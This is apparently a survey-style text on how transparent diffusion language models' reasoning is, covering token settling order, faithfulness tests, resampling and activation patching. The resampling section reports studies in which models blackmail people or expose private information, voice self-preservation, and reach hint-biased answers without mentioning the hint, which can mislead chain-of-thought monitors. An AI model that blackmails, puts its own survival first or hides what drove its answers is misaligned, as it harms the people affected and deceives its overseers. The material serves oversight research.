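An autoregressive model writes its tokens in order, so if it writes "The answer is 8" and then explains why, the explanation can't have helped it choose the 8, though an explanation written first may have. In *how transparent is diffusiongemma and why it matters*, a summary of their paper, Engels and colleagues add that a reader of an autoregressive model's text knows exactly what state the model was in when it generated each token.

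Later words can influence earlier ones in a DiffusionGemma canvas, so the order of the words doesn't reliably show the order in which the model formed its answer. If a finished canvas gives the answer 8 followed by an explanation, the model may have guessed 8 and then justified it, or it may have worked through the explanation and filled in the answer last. The text can be identical in both cases, so researchers need to save more than the final text to recover the order.

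Engels and colleagues built a tool that displays the saved data from a run in three ways. The simplest shows the draft response formed by the most probable token at each position after a given step, with a heatmap of when each position stopped changing. The second plots the probability of one chosen token across the canvas, and the third lists the leading candidates at every position and step.

Because the sampler overwrites uncertain positions with random tokens, a draft can contain a readable guess that never appeared on the canvas.

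### Length before content

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one denoising step, the model was still uncertain about most of the words, but it assigned nearly 100% probability to padding (the token that fills unused space after a response) at every position beyond about 55. The finished response was 50 tokens long.

They turned these padding probabilities into an estimate of the length L after step t:

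E_t[L] = Σ_i (1 − p_t(i))

Here p_t(i) is the probability that position i contains padding. Each term is the probability that a position contains text, so the sum is the expected number of positions with text. For example, a canvas of six positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 has an expected length of 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 3.4 tokens.

When the researchers varied the number of sentences requested, the length estimate after one step closely tracked the final length, and two steps later it was almost exact. This was a favorable test because they used a single prompt that specified how many sentences to write.

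The finished text shows how long the response is but not when the model settled on that length. The drafts show roughly where the padding begins. A more precise estimate requires saving the probability of only one token at each position, which takes little storage.

A model may fill in padding early without having planned its response. *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) found that samplers that fill in the most certain positions first tend to fill both ends of a sequence early. It attributes this to attention favoring nearby positions, which raises the model's confidence near the boundaries. That finding concerns masked models, and DiffusionGemma may differ.

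### Code from the outline inward

DiffusionGemma often settles the outline of a program before the details. In one example, Engels and colleagues asked it for a Python function that finds the longest contiguous subarray in a list of integers. The model first settled the function's name and the markers around the code block, and then the main loop. It settled the comments and the variables that track the result after that, although some of these appear above the loop.

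The drafts show that the model wrote the loop before it chose the variable. Someone who read only the finished function might conclude the opposite, because the variable is set up before it is used. The drafts are enough to establish the order in this case because the model was filling in a single version of the program and didn't need to discard anything. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern in many other code prompts.

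### Eight squares or nine

In the clearest example of a changed answer, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma, "How many square numbers are there between 400 and 800?" and told it to state its answer before its reasoning.

The first square above 400 is 21² = 441 and the last below 800 is 28² = 784, so the answer is 28 − 21 + 1 = 8. Counting 400 itself (20²) would give nine.

By about the fourth step, DiffusionGemma's draft gave the answer as 9, with moderate confidence. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the reasoning below the answer, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8 with much higher confidence. The 9 may have come from counting 400, or it may have been a guess that was off by one.

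The finished text contains just the 8, so only the drafts show that the answer changed. Saving the canvases might not be enough, because the model assigned the 9 moderate confidence at most, and that digit may never have appeared on one.

In some runs the model did not correct itself, but committed to an early answer before the reasoning had settled. This was common when the correct answer had a different number of tokens from the early one, because correcting it would have shifted everything after it. But it also happened when no shift was necessary. Engels and colleagues suggest that self-correction may depend on the model staying uncertain about the answer until the reasoning is finished.

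If so, making a diffusion model faster could make lock-in more common. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the last stage of training lowered the uncertainty in the model's predictions, which let it stop after fewer steps. The same stage improved its benchmark scores, so any increase in lock-in didn't outweigh the benefits. Comparing the model before and after this stage on answer-first questions would test this.

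### Why hard answers settle late

Masked diffusion models can also settle an answer after settling the reasoning that follows it in the text. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 arithmetic problems. In each problem, the model had to compute the result of a formula using values stated in sentences such as "The secret key X is 7", which were hidden in a long passage of irrelevant text. The formulas had four levels of difficulty.

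The researchers had LLaDA put its answer at the start of a 256-token response, which it filled in over 256 steps. The table shows the average step at which the answer was complete. LLaDA's usual sampler fills in the most confident prediction next, wherever it is in the response. For comparison, the researchers also forced the model to fill in its response from left to right.

| Formula | Usual sampler | Left to right |
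|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that LLaDA assigns lower confidence to harder answers, so the sampler fills them in after the easier reasoning tokens. They think this explains why LLaDA loses relatively little accuracy when the answer comes before the reasoning. Its accuracy on these problems was 69.0% with the reasoning first and 57.3% with the answer first. The accuracy of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, fell from 91.8% to 29.4%.

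But a late answer shows that the model had low confidence, which may mean either that it was waiting for useful reasoning or that it couldn't solve the problem. LLaDA took longest on the hardest formula, yet it got only one of those 109 problems right, and it settled that answer earlier than it typically settled the wrong ones.

The order also explains only part of LLaDA's advantage. With left-to-right filling, LLaDA had to fill in its answer before its reasoning, much as Qwen2.5 did. It still got 47.2% right, compared with 64.0% when the reasoning came first. That is a relative drop of 26%, compared with 68% for Qwen2.5. One possible reason is that LLaDA computes at all the blank positions while choosing the answer, even before it puts any words there.

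Training also matters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, giving the answer before the reasoning lowered LLaDA's accuracy by at most 4% in relative terms, compared with 67% for Qwen2.5 and 46% for Dream, the diffusion model built from Qwen2.5's weights. DiffusionGemma was also converted from an autoregressive model, so it may handle answer-first prompts less well than LLaDA's results suggest.

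### Words without a fixed place

Sometimes DiffusionGemma assigns probability to the same word at several neighboring positions, as if the word had been determined but its position had not. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. When they asked for a function that checks whether brackets are balanced, "bracket" was a candidate across much of the function's description before settling into its final positions. Line breaks were spread even more widely.

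Suppose "bracket" has probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 at positions 41, 42 and 43. These sum to 1, so the expected number of occurrences in that range is one, even though the prediction at each position looks uncertain on its own. The finished text doesn't show this, and a draft shows "bracket" only at positions where it is the top candidate. A researcher therefore needs to examine the full distributions at several positions together.

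Token smearing requires the model to predict a word while the text before it is still uncertain. Engels and colleagues found no smearing when the model continued a Collatz sequence, in which each number determines the next (an even number is halved, and an odd number is tripled and increased by one). The model couldn't predict more than one number ahead, so there were no predictions of later numbers to smear.

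### Two drafts at once

DiffusionGemma can also hold two versions of a longer passage at once, which Engels and colleagues call sequence smearing. This happened in the squares problem just before the model settled on 9. It assigned roughly equal probability to a one-digit answer and a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The two-digit version needed an extra token, so every later word was one position further to the right. If the response began with the number, the two versions would line up like this:

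| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit version | 1 | 2 | square | numbers |
| One-digit version | 9 | square | numbers | between |

The draft takes the top candidate at each position separately, so it could mix the two versions and read "1 square square between". A researcher needs the full distributions to see that there are two versions.

Even those don't show which words belong together, because they give a probability for each token at each position but not for combinations of tokens. Two candidates at each of four positions make 16 combinations, and only two of them are the versions in the table. Grammar makes it easy to pick out the right two here, but it would help much less if both versions were the same length and most combinations made sense.

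Engels and colleagues compare sequence smearing to beam search, which keeps and extends several candidate texts. But beam search stores every candidate as a complete text that a researcher can read. Engels and colleagues find the comparison somewhat concerning for transparency, although they saw the model use sequence smearing only for spacing and found no convincing case of two versions with different meanings.

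The researchers who repeated the bottleneck experiment found something closer to such a case. They asked DiffusionGemma for a word-level palindrome, a sentence with the same word order forward and backward. For the first few steps the text was "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which isn't a palindrome. It then changed to a correct one, "All for one and one for all". The second phrase had started with almost no probability and gradually gained it from the first, so for a time the distributions contained both. A later section covers the effect of removing the second phrase.

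### A digit that disappears

In the examples so far, the finished text contains most of what a reader needs to understand how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues also found a case where a token that seems to have been important is missing from the finished text.

In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, where each term is the sum of the two before it, and write "Gold" in place of the 3 in any number ending in 3. With the ordinary Fibonacci numbers, 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. The model has to use 13 to calculate 21 but must not leave 13 in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, can't do the task without a chain of thought.

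When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often predicted the digit 3 first and replaced it with "Gold" only after the later terms had settled. This replacement is visible only in the drafts.

The replacement sometimes failed. "Gold" might then rank second or third at the right position without ever becoming the top candidate. The drafts alone would show a 3 that never changed, as if the model had ignored the instruction, but the full distributions show that the correct replacement was among its candidates. Engels and colleagues suspect that this is another form of lock-in, in which the model can't easily undo a confident early prediction.

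They describe the 3 as causally necessary for the later terms. The order of events fits that description, but they don't report removing the 3 to see whether those terms would be wrong. The model might have been able to calculate the later terms from activations that never appeared as a token.

### Measuring the order across many responses

Engels and colleagues chose these examples because they were interesting, and they list the frequency of such behavior as an open question. Other researchers measured the order in which DiffusionGemma settles its tokens over larger sets of responses and found that it mostly works from left to right, with many exceptions.

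Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded the pass on which the sampler first kept a token at each position. They collected 600 responses, using 20 prompts for each of six kinds of task and five random seeds per prompt. To summarize the order, they used a rank correlation called Kendall's τ_b, which compares every pair of tokens in a response:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D) · (C + D + T))

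C is the number of pairs in which the sampler kept the left-hand token first, D is the number in which it kept the right-hand token first, and T is the number in which it kept both on the same pass. A score of 1 means strict left-to-right order, and 0 means no overall direction.

Ties lower the score even when no tokens are out of order. If the sampler keeps the first two of four tokens on one pass and the last two on the next, then C is 4, D is 0 and T is 2, so the score is 4 / √24, or about 0.82. Ties are common in DiffusionGemma, which kept between 6 and 26 tokens per pass on average, depending on the task.

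The last column of the table corrects for this by leaving out the ties. Its values are approximate because they are calculated from the other two columns, which contain averages.

| Task | τ_b | Pairs kept on the same pass | Other pairs in left-to-right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 0.51 | 28% | 80% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 49% | 80% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19% | 84% |
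| Short factual questions | 0.46 | 50% | 83% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 11% | 77% |
| JSON (structured data) | −0.04 | 72% | 46% |

Asaria and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disorder to ties, but if the math responses had been perfectly ordered apart from their ties, they would have scored about 0.85 instead of 0.51. So DiffusionGemma does settle a substantial minority of tokens out of order. In JSON, where the format largely determines the punctuation and field names, it shows almost no preference for either direction.

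The order looks more regular at a larger scale. When the researchers compared bins of tokens from the math responses, the score rose from 0.59 with 4 tokens per bin to 0.91 with 64. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that DiffusionGemma began one paragraph before the next, but not that it settled the words of a sentence in order. The researchers dated each bin by its earliest token, so the score doesn't show that the model finished one paragraph before beginning the next.

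Writing code from a description had the highest score of the six tasks, which means the model usually stays fairly close to left-to-right order. The outline-first example shows that it can depart from that order. This is consistent with a high score because the score is an average over all pairs, and a function can be mostly in order even if the model adds a few variables and comments late.

The results depend on how researchers define settling. Asaria and colleagues first got a score of about −0.9, which would mean that DiffusionGemma worked almost entirely backward. This was because the padding at the end of each canvas settles very early, so they excluded the padding. They also treated a position as settled when the sampler first kept a token there, even if it later dropped that token. Such reversals happened 4,524 times, and only 220 of the 600 responses had none. If the sampler had kept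 the 9 in the squares problem, this method would date the answer to that step and miss the correction. However, the scores for the 220 responses without reversals were similar to the overall results.

The replication of the bottleneck experiment measured order differently. At each step, it averaged the positions of all the tokens that had settled so far, with 0 as the left edge of the text and 1 as the right. This average starts near 0 if a model works from left to right and near 1 if it works backward, and in both cases it reaches about 0.5 when the whole text has settled.

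One study tested DiffusionGemma on poems, a task in which it had to present its reasoning in reverse, and science questions from GPQA, which usually require step-by-step deduction. The order in which DiffusionGemma settled its tokens followed the logical direction of the task, but with a bias toward working left to right. The model may have inherited that bias from Gemma 4.

### Order and cause

Engels and colleagues argue that the order of a model's predictions can give insight into how it assembles an answer, even when the finished text doesn't. But a token that settles earlier didn't necessarily influence one that settles later. Both may depend on the prompt or on a third token.

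A token may also settle early just because it is easy to predict. *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* found that line breaks, periods and words such as "the" tend to settle before more meaningful words. A list of tokens in the order they settled would therefore begin with many that have little to do with the reasoning.

With LLaDA, the order can at least rule out some explanations. Only the partly filled text passes from one step to the next, so a token that LLaDA fills in on step 5 can't depend on which token it chooses for another position on step 7. This isn't true of DiffusionGemma, because its self-conditioning vectors also pass on predictions for positions that haven't settled. A likely answer can therefore influence the reasoning on step 5 even if the answer doesn't settle until step 7. In the squares problem, for instance, the early 9 could have affected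 how the model began its explanation, although the explanation later led it to 8.

Researchers can test for dependence by changing one part of the state and observing how the rest changes. *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version for masked models. The researcher fills in one blank with the correct token, leaves the other blanks alone, and measures how much the model's prediction at another position changes. A large change means that the prediction depends on the token that was filled in, regardless of which of the two positions the model would have settled first.

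This test requires the correct text in advance and can miss predictions that depend on several blanks at once. For example, if an answer is the sum of two missing numbers, revealing only one may barely change the prediction. Later sections cover experiments that edit the written reasoning or the model's activations to see whether the answer changes.

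## Testing a reasoning trace by editing and resampling it

Researchers can check whether a model used its written reasoning by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. With autoregressive models, most of these tests depend on cutting the text at a chosen point and having the model continue from there.

### Cutting the reasoning short or adding a mistake

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes two simple tests that later work built on. In the truncation test, researchers cut a finished chain of thought partway through and prompt the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after two of its ten steps as after all ten, the last eight probably made no difference. In the mistake test, researchers put an error into one step and have the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, that suggests it didn't depend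 on that step, although the model may instead have corrected the error.

Reasoning is post-hoc if the model produces it after reaching its conclusion. Post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate. For example, someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 can correctly explain why. Reasoning that did affect an answer can still misdescribe how the model reached it.

Both tests can miss effects that are too small to change the answer. *LIFT* (2025) instead replaces one step and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes:

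faithfulness(r_i) = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, r is the original reasoning and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same reasoning with step i replaced. If the replacement lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Autoregressive models often do badly on such tests. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), moderately sized open models usually gave answers that matched their intermediate results, but often failed to update those answers when researchers edited the results. Edits that introduced errors generally changed answers more easily than edits that corrected errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found signs of post-hoc rationalization in frontier models, which sometimes changed facts from one version of a question to another in ways that supported a biased answer. Some rationalization in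 DiffusionGemma would therefore be unsurprising even if it reasoned exactly as Gemma 4 does.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

Forcing an early answer can miss the importance of a plan. Suppose a model is asked how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the correct answer is 19. If the model writes that it will check by converting the number to decimal, and researchers force an answer right after that sentence, it will probably still answer 20 because it hasn't done the conversion yet. The test would then attribute the correction only to the later calculation, although the model would not have done that calculation without the plan.

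Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this problem by having the model write out the rest of its reasoning. To measure the importance of a sentence S_i, they follow these steps:

1. They keep the text before S_i and have the model continue from there 100 times. Each run begins with a new sentence, T_i, in place of S_i.
2. They keep S_i as well and again have the model continue 100 times.
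3. From the runs without S_i, they discard those in which T_i means much the same as S_i. They judge this by the cosine similarity of the two sentences' embeddings, which has to be below the median for sentence pairs in their data.
4. They compare the final answers in the remaining runs with those in the runs that kept S_i.

For the comparison, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

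importance(S_i) = Σ_a p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of runs without the sentence that end in answer a, and q(a) is the same share for runs with it. If a model answers 19 in 30% of runs without the sentence and 80% of runs with it, and answers 20 in the rest, the sentence's importance is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

The same runs can measure how one sentence affects a later one:

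importance(S_i → S_later) = P(S_later appears | S_i kept) − P(S_later appears | S_i replaced)

A later sentence counts as appearing in a run if the run contains a sentence with nearly the same meaning. If it appears in 70% of runs with the earlier sentence and 20% of runs without it, the importance is 0.5. A negative value means the earlier sentence makes the later one less likely. With 100 runs in each group, chance could move this result by about 0.12 in either direction, and by more if the filter removes some runs.

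Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked from an earlier step, had the greatest effect on the final answer. Calculations had ranked highest under the method that forces an early answer. This fits the hexadecimal example, because the model often does the calculation once it has made the plan.

The evidence comes mainly from 20 reasoning traces by one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the effect on later sentences. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20), partly because blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences.

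Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so 100 runs from every sentence would generate roughly 30 million tokens for one trace. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) propose a method that takes less compute. It deletes one sentence at a time and measures how much less probable the remaining sentences become, which needs only about one pass through the model per sentence. But it explains one particular trace, and can't show what the model would have written instead.

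### Why handwritten edits have weaker effects

Researchers could save effort by writing the replacement sentence themselves. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works as well as resampling. They used scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or expose private information, and inserted sentences meant to discourage it from doing so, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

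Some of the sentences were off-policy, meaning that the model was unlikely to write them at that point. The researchers wrote some of these themselves and took others from different models or from other runs of the same model. For the on-policy version, they had the model continue from the same text many times and selected a sentence that expressed the intended meaning.

Handwritten (off-policy) sentences mostly had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail someone or expose information, while resampled (on-policy) sentences had larger and more consistent effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The immediate effect on the model's plan differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the plan changed after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of resampled ones. But handwritten sentences had no visible effect 24.5% of the time, about twice as often as resampled ones.

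Macar and colleagues explain that off-policy sentences often don't fit the surrounding text, so the model ignores them or quickly reverses them. Sentences taken from the model's reasoning in other runs were no more effective than handwritten ones, which suggests that fit with the preceding text matters more than style. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a step was unimportant.

Even a good replacement may not remove an idea, since the model can bring it back a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to resample before the idea stops returning, and call this number its resilience. They then calculate importance using only runs in which the idea never returns. Statements about self-preservation, such as a model's claim that its survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail.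 Plans to use someone's secret against them had more effect. A monitor that treated the statements about survival as the reason for the blackmail would have misread the model's motive.

Resampling can also reveal influences that the model never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first few sentences of each into a prompt with no hint and had the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently biased many small choices, and no single sentence would have revealed it.

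### Which steps need a fixed prefix

Resampling assumes in three places that the text before the chosen sentence is fixed.

- **Cutting the text.** The researcher keeps the earlier sentences and discards the rest, so the earlier ones mustn't depend on what comes later. On a canvas, the third sentence may have settled after the fifth and been shaped by it. Removing the fifth sentence would then leave part of its influence behind.
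- **Continuing from the cut.** The text that remains has to be everything the model needs to continue, which isn't the case in the middle of a DiffusionGemma canvas.
- **Comparing the runs.** The two sets of runs should differ only in the chosen sentence when they separate. An autoregressive model has written nothing beyond that sentence, so researchers can safely select a replacement that expresses doubt. A diffusion model may settle the replacement together with parts of the answer, and selecting for doubt would also select for those.

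Dividing the text into sentences, comparing their meanings and calculating the KL divergence work the same way for any model. The method of Wei and colleagues needs more changes because it measures each sentence's probability given only the text before it. Its table of influences is empty below the diagonal, since no sentence can affect an earlier one, but on a canvas the whole table could contain effects. DiffusionGemma can calculate these probabilities in its one-token-at-a-time mode, but the results would not describe how it fills a canvas.

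Erasing a sentence from a masked diffusion model's canvas doesn't necessarily remove its influence either. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the activations at one blank can help the model fill another, so a sentence can affect an answer before any of its words appear on the canvas. If a researcher blanks out the sentence, the model may reconstruct much of its content from the remaining text.

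### Substitutes for resampling on a canvas

Three methods can partly replace sentence-level resampling, but they answer different questions.

| Method | What stays fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Pin or corrupt positions | Chosen tokens, at every denoising step | Would the answer change if the reasoning were different? |
| Restart from a denoising step | The complete saved state at that step | What had the model still not decided? |
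| Resample at a canvas boundary | All finished canvases | How did this canvas affect the ones after it? |

Pinning means putting chosen tokens on the canvas and preventing the sampler from changing them. Unlike autoregressive resampling, it can also test how an answer influences the reasoning before it, by fixing the answer and having the model fill in the reasoning. But pinned text is usually off-policy, so the results may understate the influence of reasoning the model would have produced itself. Pinning also departs further from normal conditions for DiffusionGemma than for LLaDA, which always keeps the tokens it has placed.

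Restarting from a denoising step keeps the model closer to its normal behavior. The researcher restores a saved state and runs the remaining steps many times with different random draws. If all runs restarted from step 5 or later give the same answer, the answer was effectively settled by step 5. However, this tests the effect of a step rather than a sentence. Asaria and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma can keep more than 20 tokens in one pass, so most of a sentence may appear at once, along with words from elsewhere in the text. The method also requires random sampling, because a model such as LLaDA produces identical text each time if it always fills in its most confident prediction.

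The original method works without changes at canvas boundaries, where DiffusionGemma's reasoning is autoregressive, as Engels and colleagues note. A researcher can keep the first three canvases, generate the fourth 100 times and compare the final answers. They can also move finished canvases from a prompt with a hint to one without it, as Macar and colleagues did with sentences. The main loss is precision, because a 256-token canvas holds about nine sentences of the average length in *Thought Anchors*, and a plan and the calculation that follows it could easily fall in the same canvas. A response that fits in a single canvas has no boundary at which to resample or edit.

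A researcher could get around this by putting the finished text before a chosen sentence into the prompt and starting a new canvas there. This would show what DiffusionGemma tends to write after that text, but not how the removed sentence affected the original response, because that sentence may already have shaped the text in the prompt.

Researchers can resample a looped model's text as usual, but this leaves the computation inside the loops untouched. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) says that researchers can't apply the standard test to such a model's latent reasoning because they can't manipulate that reasoning as they would text. A later section covers attempts to perturb continuous thoughts.

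### Scrambling DiffusionGemma's reasoning

The researchers who repeated the bottleneck experiment used pinning to test whether DiffusionGemma's answers depend on its reasoning. They pinned the reasoning from a normal response at every denoising step, replaced a fraction of its tokens with random ones and had the model fill in the answer. They called the result susceptibility:

χ = share of runs in which the answer differs from the one the model gives with its own reasoning pinned intact

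For example, if scrambling the reasoning changes the answer in 12 of 20 runs, χ is 0.6. A value near zero means the model reaches the same answer even when much of its reasoning is gibberish.

They used four families of problems:

- questions with a tempting wrong answer, from or similar to the cognitive reflection test (the best-known asks for the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more)
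- counting and listing
- harder arithmetic and listing
- chains in which the model has to calculate something and then transform the result

Three language models rated each problem's difficulty from only the question and the correct answer. The researchers also recorded the commitment time, the denoising step after which the generated answer stopped changing, and took its median over five runs.

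Difficulty, susceptibility and commitment time tended to rise together, so DiffusionGemma's answers to harder problems usually depended more on the reasoning and settled later. On problems with low susceptibility, entropy, the sampler's measure of uncertainty, became low for the answer before it did for the reasoning, while on problems with high susceptibility it stayed high for the answer until the reasoning had settled.

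If an answer settles early and stays the same when the reasoning is scrambled, this suggests that the reasoning is a post-hoc rationalization. DiffusionGemma may have added the explanation only because its training data usually contained one, in which case a monitor would learn little from it about how the model reached the answer. Post-hoc rationalization seems to happen mainly on easier problems, which is reassuring if the behavior that monitors look for requires difficult reasoning.

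High susceptibility may also partly measure uncertainty, because an answer the model is unsure about is easier to change in any way. Randomizing an equal number of tokens outside the reasoning would help separate uncertainty from dependence on the reasoning. Low susceptibility is also ambiguous, because pinning a token doesn't by itself pin the self-conditioning vector at the same position. DiffusionGemma was trained to repair random tokens, so it might reconstruct the missing reasoning in its predictions and pass it on through the vectors. The answer would then stay the same even though it depended on the reasoning.

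The problem set was small and the researchers chose the families themselves, so differences between the families could account for much of the correlation. The entropy comparison used only one run per problem. The researchers didn't run the same test on Gemma 4, so the results can't show whether diffusion made post-hoc rationalization more common.

### Forced verdicts in LLaDA

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave LLaDA a claim with evidence and asked it for a one-word verdict and a short justification, to test how each influenced the other. LLaDA settled the verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt told it to give the justification first.

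Devasier first locked in the wrong verdict and had LLaDA write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the correct answer. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic but sometimes with invented facts. In one example, the evidence gave no date for a judge's confirmation, but LLaDA supplied a wrong one and used it to reject a true claim.

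He then held these flawed justifications fixed, hid words that gave away the verdict, and had LLaDA fill in only the verdict. It was correct 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when he used justifications written by people. The 97.1% may partly reflect how clearly the human-written justifications point to a conclusion, so a better comparison is LLaDA's normal accuracy of 86.2% when the verdict comes first.

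LLaDA's verdict depends heavily on the justification when the justification is already there, but the model normally generates the verdict before most of the justification. In general, pinning can show that the reasoning is able to change an answer, but not that it did so in the original run.

### Making the answer wait

Another approach is to delay the answer without editing the reasoning. Devasier prevented LLaDA from filling in the verdict until it had written a given share of the justification. Accuracy fell from 86.2% with no delay to 79.2% with a 50% delay and 71.9% with a 90% delay. The model often predicted the correct verdict early and then changed it after making mistakes in the justification.

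Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on math problems in *Answer First, Reason Later*. They turned 640 grade-school problems into multiple-choice questions, reserved one position on the canvas for the answer, and kept that position blank until about halfway through generation. As a control, they delayed a single reasoning token that would otherwise have settled at about the same time as the answer.

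| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying the reasoning token did. The control shows that early delays don't all help equally, but the answer may be an unusually influential token. Yeom and colleagues suggest delaying other influential tokens to test this.

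The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. In a math problem, later steps need the results of earlier ones. Devasier's prompts already contained the evidence, so LLaDA could often judge the claim without writing anything, and a longer wait mainly gave it more chances to make a mistake. In both studies, the written text could make the delayed answer better or worse.

Yeom and colleagues also measured how often answers came first without any intervention. They counted a response as answer-first if the answer settled before the median token of the reasoning. On ordinary grade-school problems, 15.9% of LLaDA's responses were answer-first. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised this to 24.5%.

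On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 73.9% of LLaDA's responses were answer-first. This complicates the pattern in DiffusionGemma, where harder problems had later answers, and the similar pattern Yu and colleagues found in LLaDA's arithmetic. Canvas size may be part of the reason. LLaDA typically filled in 77% of its reasoning after the answer with 512 positions, but only 2% with 1,024. Dream filled in only 1% to 2% of its reasoning after the answer at any size tested, perhaps because it began as an autoregressive model.

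The format of the answer also matters. With a position reserved for the answer, Dream settled it less than 1% of the way through the process, compared with 42% on MATH-500, though the different tasks may explain part of the change. Devasier asked for JSON output with a one-word verdict, which may also have led LLaDA to settle its verdicts early. Applications often require such fixed fields so that software can read the answer, and these fields may make post-hoc reasoning more common than in ordinary text.

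## Activation patching and circuit analysis

Pinning and resampling can show that a piece of text affects the answer, but not which parts of the network produce the effect. Activation patching tests this by copying a vector from one run of a model into another. It only requires that a researcher can save and overwrite the network's internal values, so it doesn't need a written trace. But researchers developed it largely on autoregressive models, and some of their usual shortcuts fail on a canvas.

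### Copying one activation between two runs

*PatchLens* illustrates the method with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model represents the difference, a researcher runs it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the Colosseum prompt.
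3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one from the clean run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied vector contains information that is enough to change it. Researchers often report the share of the difference that the patch recovers:

recovered share = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

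Here each P is the probability of "Paris". If it is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.41 in the patched run, the patch recovers 0.39 / 0.78, or half the difference.

Activation patching tests whether a component is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, researchers ablate it by replacing its output with zeros or an average. The two tests can disagree when two components each supply the answer, because patching either one may restore the answer, while ablating only one leaves it unchanged.

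Every patch takes a full extra pass through the network, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out, so testing every layer and position of a large model takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching approximates the effect of each patch by multiplying the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activation. It needs only a few passes to estimate these effects across the whole network.

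The result also depends on the choice of prompts. Both prompts in the example ask for a city, so patching between them can't reveal the components that detect a request for a city. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists other choices that can change the result, including the type of corruption and the measure of success. It cites advice to treat patching as evidence that a component contributes under a particular setup, not as a full account of the model's algorithm.

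### From patches to circuits

A circuit is a set of components, usually attention heads and MLPs, and the connections between them that together are enough to produce a particular behavior. Each attention layer contains several heads with their own queries, keys and values, and an MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately. Researchers patch or ablate components to find those with large effects, then do the same with individual connections to find which components feed into which others.

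A standard example is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If each name is one token and a text mentions "Marta Lindqvist", the circuit predicts "Lindqvist" when "Marta" appears again.

- In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Lindqvist" now contains a record that "Marta" came before.
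- In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Marta" computes a query that matches this record, so it attends to "Lindqvist".
- The induction head's output raises the logit of "Lindqvist" as the next token.

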